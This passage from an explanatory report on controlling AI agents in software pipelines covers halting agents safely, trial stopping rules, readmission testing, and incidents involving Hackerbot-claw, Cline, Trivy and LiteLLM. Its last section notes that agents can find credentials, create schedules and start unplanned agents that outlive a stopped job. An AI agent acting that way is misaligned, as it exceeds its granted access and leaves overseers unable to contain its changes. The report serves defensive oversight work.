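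It is usually better to let the current command finish and refuse the next one that would change anything. The agent can still read, so it can report what remains, and a person can then complete or reverse the change. Uploads of data outside the company are an exception, because interrupting one limits how much data leaves. Teams can also design changes so that the system works after every stage. If the agent added the new column, switched the code over and removed the old column only later, customers could still open their invoices no matter when it was halted.

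New stopping rules, like new policies, should start with a report-only trial. Elastic's detector can send its verdicts to a shared, searchable record, where a team could look for one account that triggers alerts in several repositories within an hour. That pattern could justify an automatic stop. Hackerbot-claw targeted a second Datadog repository about two hours after the first, so a slightly longer window would have caught it.

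### Readmission

Before an agent returns to the pipeline, the team should recreate the failed task in an isolated copy that has fake credentials and includes whatever led to the failure. After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%.

Team members should therefore also fix the control that failed and test it separately, by issuing the dangerous command themselves and confirming that something blocks it. If nothing does, the agent isn't ready to return with the same access, however well it behaved in its own test. Cline didn't readmit its triage agent, and decided that any replacement would be read-only and have no shell. LiteLLM, a software project that the Trivy campaign also reached, was similarly cautious and resumed releases after the security company Mandiant had completed a forensic audit (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). A forensic audit is too much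 for a repair agent that edited the wrong file, but reasonable for anything that publishes software.

### Does stopping the job stop the harm?

This eighth assumption was reasonable for a script that compiled code or ran tests, since killing it usually left nothing worse than a few temporary files. It was already false for scripts that published software or handled credentials, as the Trivy compromise shows. Agents make it false more often because they can find credentials, create schedules and start other agents that nobody planned for, and whoever stops the job may not know about them.

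An incident is over when the old credentials no longer work and someone has accounted for every change the agent made, which may be weeks after the job has stopped. Cline had removed its agent entirely eight days before the harm occurred. At Datadog, nobody stopped the second attempt in time, but it did little harm because the token had few permissions.
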